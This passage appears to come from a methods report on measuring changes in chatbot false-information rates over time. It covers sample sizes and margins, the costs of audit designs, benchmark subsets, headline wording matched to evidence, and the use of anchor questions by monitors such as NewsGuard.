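Readers can judge a reported decline better if the report includes sample sizes and product versions. The EBU compares 362 responses from its first round with 237 from its second. It lists the products as ChatGPT Enterprise and the Pro versions of Copilot and Perplexity in the first round, and free versions in the second. Responses with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and readers can use the sample sizes to calculate a margin of about 8 points either way for that fall, if the responses are independent. Significant accuracy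 issues fell from 31% to 25%, with a margin of about 7 points, so chance could explain that change. The evidence supports roughly what the EBU says the comparison gives, "a sense of the overall direction of travel".

### What a minimal and a full design cost

The main costs are fact-checking claims and scoring answers. The table compares two designs for a panel of ten chatbots with three prompts per claim, using the same variance and correlation as above.

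| | Minimal design | Full design |
|---|---|---|
| New claims to fact-check | 10 | 40 |
| Answers from the new versions | 300 | 1,200 |
| Answers from the old versions to the same prompts | 300 | 1,200 |
| Answers to 20 anchor claims | None | 600 |
| Old answers to rescore | 200 | 400 |
| Total answers to score | 800 | 3,400 |
| Scoring time at five minutes each | 67 hours | 283 hours |
| Smallest change detectable with 80% power | 10–11 points | about 5 points |

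An ordinary round of 300 answers would take 25 hours to score at the same speed. The minimal design takes less than three times as long and could test a claimed change as large as NewsGuard's 17-point rise. The full design needs four times as many claims to halve the smallest change it can detect. An AI judge could do most of the scoring in either design, with people labelling a sample to correct its errors.

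An auditor with a large core of stable questions can also reduce the work by running only part of it. On their 519-question benchmark, She and Lin found that a fixed subset of 200 questions estimated the full score with an average error of 1.4 points. A method that chose questions to suit each run reduced the error to 1.0 point, but Meta used the fixed subset because it was simpler and allowed comparisons between runs on the same questions. She and Lin advise running the full benchmark periodically to check the subset, and recalibrating after any major change to the system.

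The International Network says it is still an open question what evaluators with little money should do first. A sensible rule is to start with whatever can't be done later. Evaluators have to run an old version on new questions before the developer withdraws that version. Rescoring can wait until someone disputes the trend, as long as evaluators have stored the answers, which costs almost nothing.

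### Matching the wording to the evidence

An auditor can use the table below to choose a headline, from the weakest claim to the strongest. The last row covers the claim that truthfulness changed little, which also needs evidence.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Does the worked case support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "This round's false-claim rate was higher" | The two published rates | Yes, 34% against 20% |
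| "The rate rose by more than chance would explain" | An interval that allows for the number of claims | Yes, with a z of 4.5 |
| "The chatbot did worse on current falsehoods" | Fresh claims chosen by the same rule, the same mix of prompts, and the same raters for both rounds | Yes, 34% against 24%, if the rule was the same |
| "The chatbot got worse" | Both versions of the product on the same questions and day, with the same raters and an interval above zero | No, the interval is −2.9 to +4.9 |
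| "The model became less truthful" | The same comparison between dated model versions with identical settings and search results, and a decline across several topics and prompt styles | No |
| "The chatbot changed very little" | An interval that lies inside a margin fixed in advance | Only if the margin was about 5 points or more |

The claim should also make clear which questions it covers. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a report on this problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report criticises evaluations for confusing accuracy on a benchmark's particular questions with accuracy more generally, and for using confidence intervals that don't match the quantity they report. The interval in the worked case treats the 400 questions as a sample, so it applies to hoaxes of the same kind. An auditor who wanted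 to describe only those 400 could get a narrower interval by asking each one many times, but would then have to say "on these questions" in the headline.

By these standards, NewsGuard's September 2025 headline that the false information *rate* had nearly doubled was defensible. To support its broader claim about the models' ability to distinguish fact from falsehood, NewsGuard would have needed to run the 2024 versions on the 2025 claims.

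### Monitors that have to change their questions

A monitor of current falsehoods, such as NewsGuard's, can't keep using last year's hoaxes, because a fixed list would soon measure how well chatbots remember old fact checks. This is a strong objection to replacing fresh questions with anchors, but a much weaker one to adding a few anchors or to running last year's model versions on this year's claims, which requires no old questions.

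The Duolingo English Test shows that a test can keep changing its questions and still report scores on one scale. According to Jewsbury and colleagues, it uses tens of thousands of questions each quarter and generates new ones automatically, initially predicting their difficulty from their content. Questions shared between successive quarters keep the scale consistent. They point out that each shared question doesn't have to behave exactly as before, as long as the set as a whole does.

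Old hoaxes are likely to fail that condition, since debunks shift the difficulty of nearly all of them in the same direction. A monitor should therefore build its core mainly from falsehoods that fact-checkers had thoroughly debunked before the first round, such as long-running health myths, and include leading and malign prompts so that the questions aren't too easy. Further debunks are less able to make these questions easier. They can't represent breaking news, and ten of them would detect only a large change, but they would help the monitor notice that a chatbot had changed and decide when to run the full comparison.

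The monitor can then publish both results. In the worked case, it could say: "The chatbot gave false answers to 34% of our questions about this round's hoaxes, up from 24% last round, scored by the same standard. Last round's version of the chatbot gave false answers to 33% of the same new questions."
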